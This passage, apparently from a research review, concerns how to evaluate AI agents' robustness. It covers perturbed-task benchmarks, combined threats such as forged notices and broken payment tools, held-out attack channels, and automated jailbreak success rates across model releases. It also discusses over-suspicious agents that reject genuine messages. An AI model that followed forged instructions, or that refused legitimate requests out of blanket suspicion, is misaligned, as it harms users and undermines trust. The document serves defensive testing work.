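| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |

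The two DeepSeek models had similar scores on the original *APEX-Agents* tasks, but Flash lost almost half of its score when the information changed and Pro lost very little. On *Toolathlon*, the two models lost nearly the same share of their scores. Across all ten models, the ranking by share lost in one environment barely predicted the ranking in the other.

The most damaging type of change also depended on the environment. Among the five models with detailed results in both environments, changes to procedures did the most harm on *APEX-Agents*, while removing information from the user's request did by far the most on *Toolathlon*. Protecting an agent against the worst change in one environment could therefore leave it vulnerable to the worst in the other.

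The percentage of its score that a model loses on altered tasks can be misleading on its own. On *APEX-Agents*, Kimi K3 lost 2.5%, the smallest loss of any model, and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 46.6%, the largest, but Flash still scored higher than Kimi K3 on the altered tasks. The rankings are also uncertain because each model attempted each version of a task only once. GLM 5.2's score of 16.0 on the original *Toolathlon* tasks represents four successes.

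### Putting several threats in one run

Xu and colleagues made one change at a time and left combinations to future work. In image experiments, networks that withstood noise and rotation separately often failed when an attacker combined them, and agents could have the same problem. Suppose a payment tool briefly stops working, a required signature is missing, and an email falsely claims that the signature is unnecessary. An agent might cope with each problem alone, but when all three occur together, the broken tool gives it a reason to look for another way to pay, and the email seems to allow paying without the signature.

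Tests with a single threat can also give away the answer. If every notice in a suite is a forgery, an agent that dismisses all notices gets a perfect score. Placing a genuine notice and a forged one in the same run prevents this.

A factorial experiment, which tests an agent with neither threat, each threat alone, and both together, can show whether two threats interact. If an agent passes 90% of runs with one threat and 80% with the other, and the failures are unrelated, it should pass about 72% of runs with both. A result of 50% would suggest that the threats make each other worse. The suite should still score each threat separately, because a single pass-or-fail result doesn't show which threat caused a failure.

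Eight threats form 28 pairs and 256 combinations, far too many to test fully on every model. Software testers avoid testing every combination by using a small set that covers every pair of conditions. For eight threats, six combinations are enough, one with no threats and five with about five threats each. The two threats in any pair then occur together at least once, and each occurs at least once without the other. Runs with five threats are not very realistic, and the cause of a failure may be hard to identify, so they are better for finding suspicious pairs than for estimating how often an agent will fail. Testers can then study those pairs in simpler runs.

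Petrova and Burden's results suggest another way to save money. A single factor explained 60.2% of the variation in their 24 models' scores on the 37 behaviors, so they propose that a few well-chosen tests could stand in for many. But this factor partly reflects general ability, with which it had a correlation of 0.72, and it hardly predicted self-preservation.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models and found only weak correlations between alignment tests. Petrova and Burden's models came from nine companies and differed widely in overall quality, which tends to produce stronger correlations. Correlations across models can't predict how a new defense will affect one of them, so a shortened suite is better for choosing between models than for checking a defense.

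### Keeping some threats out of development

A defense can look good merely because its developers adjusted it until it passed their tests. For example, Talluri's detector for gradient masking raises an alarm when a measurement exceeds a threshold, and Talluri chose the threshold so that the detector would catch at least 92% of 12 known cases. The reported detection rate is 92%, or 11 of those 12. This shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the detector would catch new cases.

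Repeatedly choosing the best version has a similar effect. Suppose a developer compares ten versions of a prompt on the same 100 tests, and each has a true pass rate of 70%. By chance alone, the best one will appear to pass about 77%. A separate set of tests, used only after the choice, would bring the estimate back to 70%.

Rewording a familiar attack is a weak test of how well a defense carries over to other attacks. Xu and colleagues found that changes to the same source of information, such as procedures, tended to affect the same tasks. When changes of the same type, such as false statements, were made to different sources, the tasks they affected overlapped less. Developers should therefore hold out whole channels, for example by developing a defense with emails and web pages and then testing it with calendar entries. The drawback is that they learn about weaknesses late, and if they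 train on the held-out cases, they can no longer use them as a test.

Hidden tests also go out of date. An adaptive tester revises its attempts in response to the model's behavior. Kurakin and colleagues found that such testing still exposes failures in models that withstand almost all fixed attacks, and that measured resistance falls as the tester becomes more capable. Reports of resistance scores from adaptive testing should therefore name the tester and state how many attempts it had. Adaptive testers should also look for genuine messages that the agent wrongly rejects. If they search only for successful attacks, developers will be tempted to fix each one by making the agent more suspicious of everything.

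Developers may also train models on the pairs. Balanced training on contrasting examples has made models better at both resisting and accepting. But a model may learn an irrelevant clue. For example, if every genuine notice in the training pairs includes a ticket number, the model may obey any notice that has one.

Test designers can keep an agent from relying on wording by using each wording once in a genuine notice and once in a forgery, so that the agent can tell them apart only by checking the register. In the hidden tests, they can replace the register with a different kind of evidence, such as a digital signature. If an agent gets 95% of the register pairs right but only 60% of the hidden ones, it has probably learned to check the register but not to check evidence in general.

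### Repeating the tests for each release

A newer model isn't always more robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested how often automated attackers could get three Anthropic models to answer harmful requests. The study was published in June 2026 with results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. All three models faced two kinds of attack on the same 7,826 requests. In an adaptive search, the attacker revised its request after seeing the model's replies, while in a persuasion attack it reframed the request only once. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

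| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Persuasion | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Both | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then fell with a minor update. A company that tested Fable 5 and assumed its successor was at least as safe would have missed an 18-fold increase in successful persuasion.

The totals also hide changes in opposite directions. On child safety requests, the success rate under adaptive search fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1, which Franco treats as evidence that targeted improvements work. But the success rate under persuasion rose from 0.1% to 4.6% on the same requests, so the combined rate hardly changed.

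Some of the apparent decline may come from the test, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco therefore regards the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. Testers could separate the effect of the new attacker from that of the new model by running the new attacker on the old model and the old attacker on the new model. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judging models must agree that an answer is harmful. Fable 5.1 is the weakest of the three models when the required number is three or more, and Opus 4.8 is the weakest when it is one or two. Fable 5 ranks best under every rule.

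Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that received a reply, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than the 0.7% and 9.5% for persuasion. This comparison is imperfect because the two models replied to different requests. Silence is a good response to a harmful request, but the study included no harmless partners, so it can't show whether Fable 5 was better at recognizing harm or simply more reluctant to answer.

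In *AgentPerturb*, the effect of altered information also changed in opposite directions on two benchmarks between GLM 5.1 and GLM 5.2. The loss in score fell from 40.5% to 27.4% on *APEX-Agents* but rose from 22.1% to 55.6% on *Toolathlon*, although *Toolathlon* had so few tasks that the increase could partly be due to chance.

Running the whole table for every release may be too expensive for a company that updates its agent weekly. It could run a random tenth of the tests each time and the full set when a score changes or it releases a major version. In Franco's study, a tenth of the persuasion tests would have produced about three successes against Fable 5 and 60 against Fable 5.1, an obvious increase. But the same sample would have included only about 75 child safety requests, and successes under adaptive search would have fallen from about eight to four, too small a change to distinguish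 from chance.
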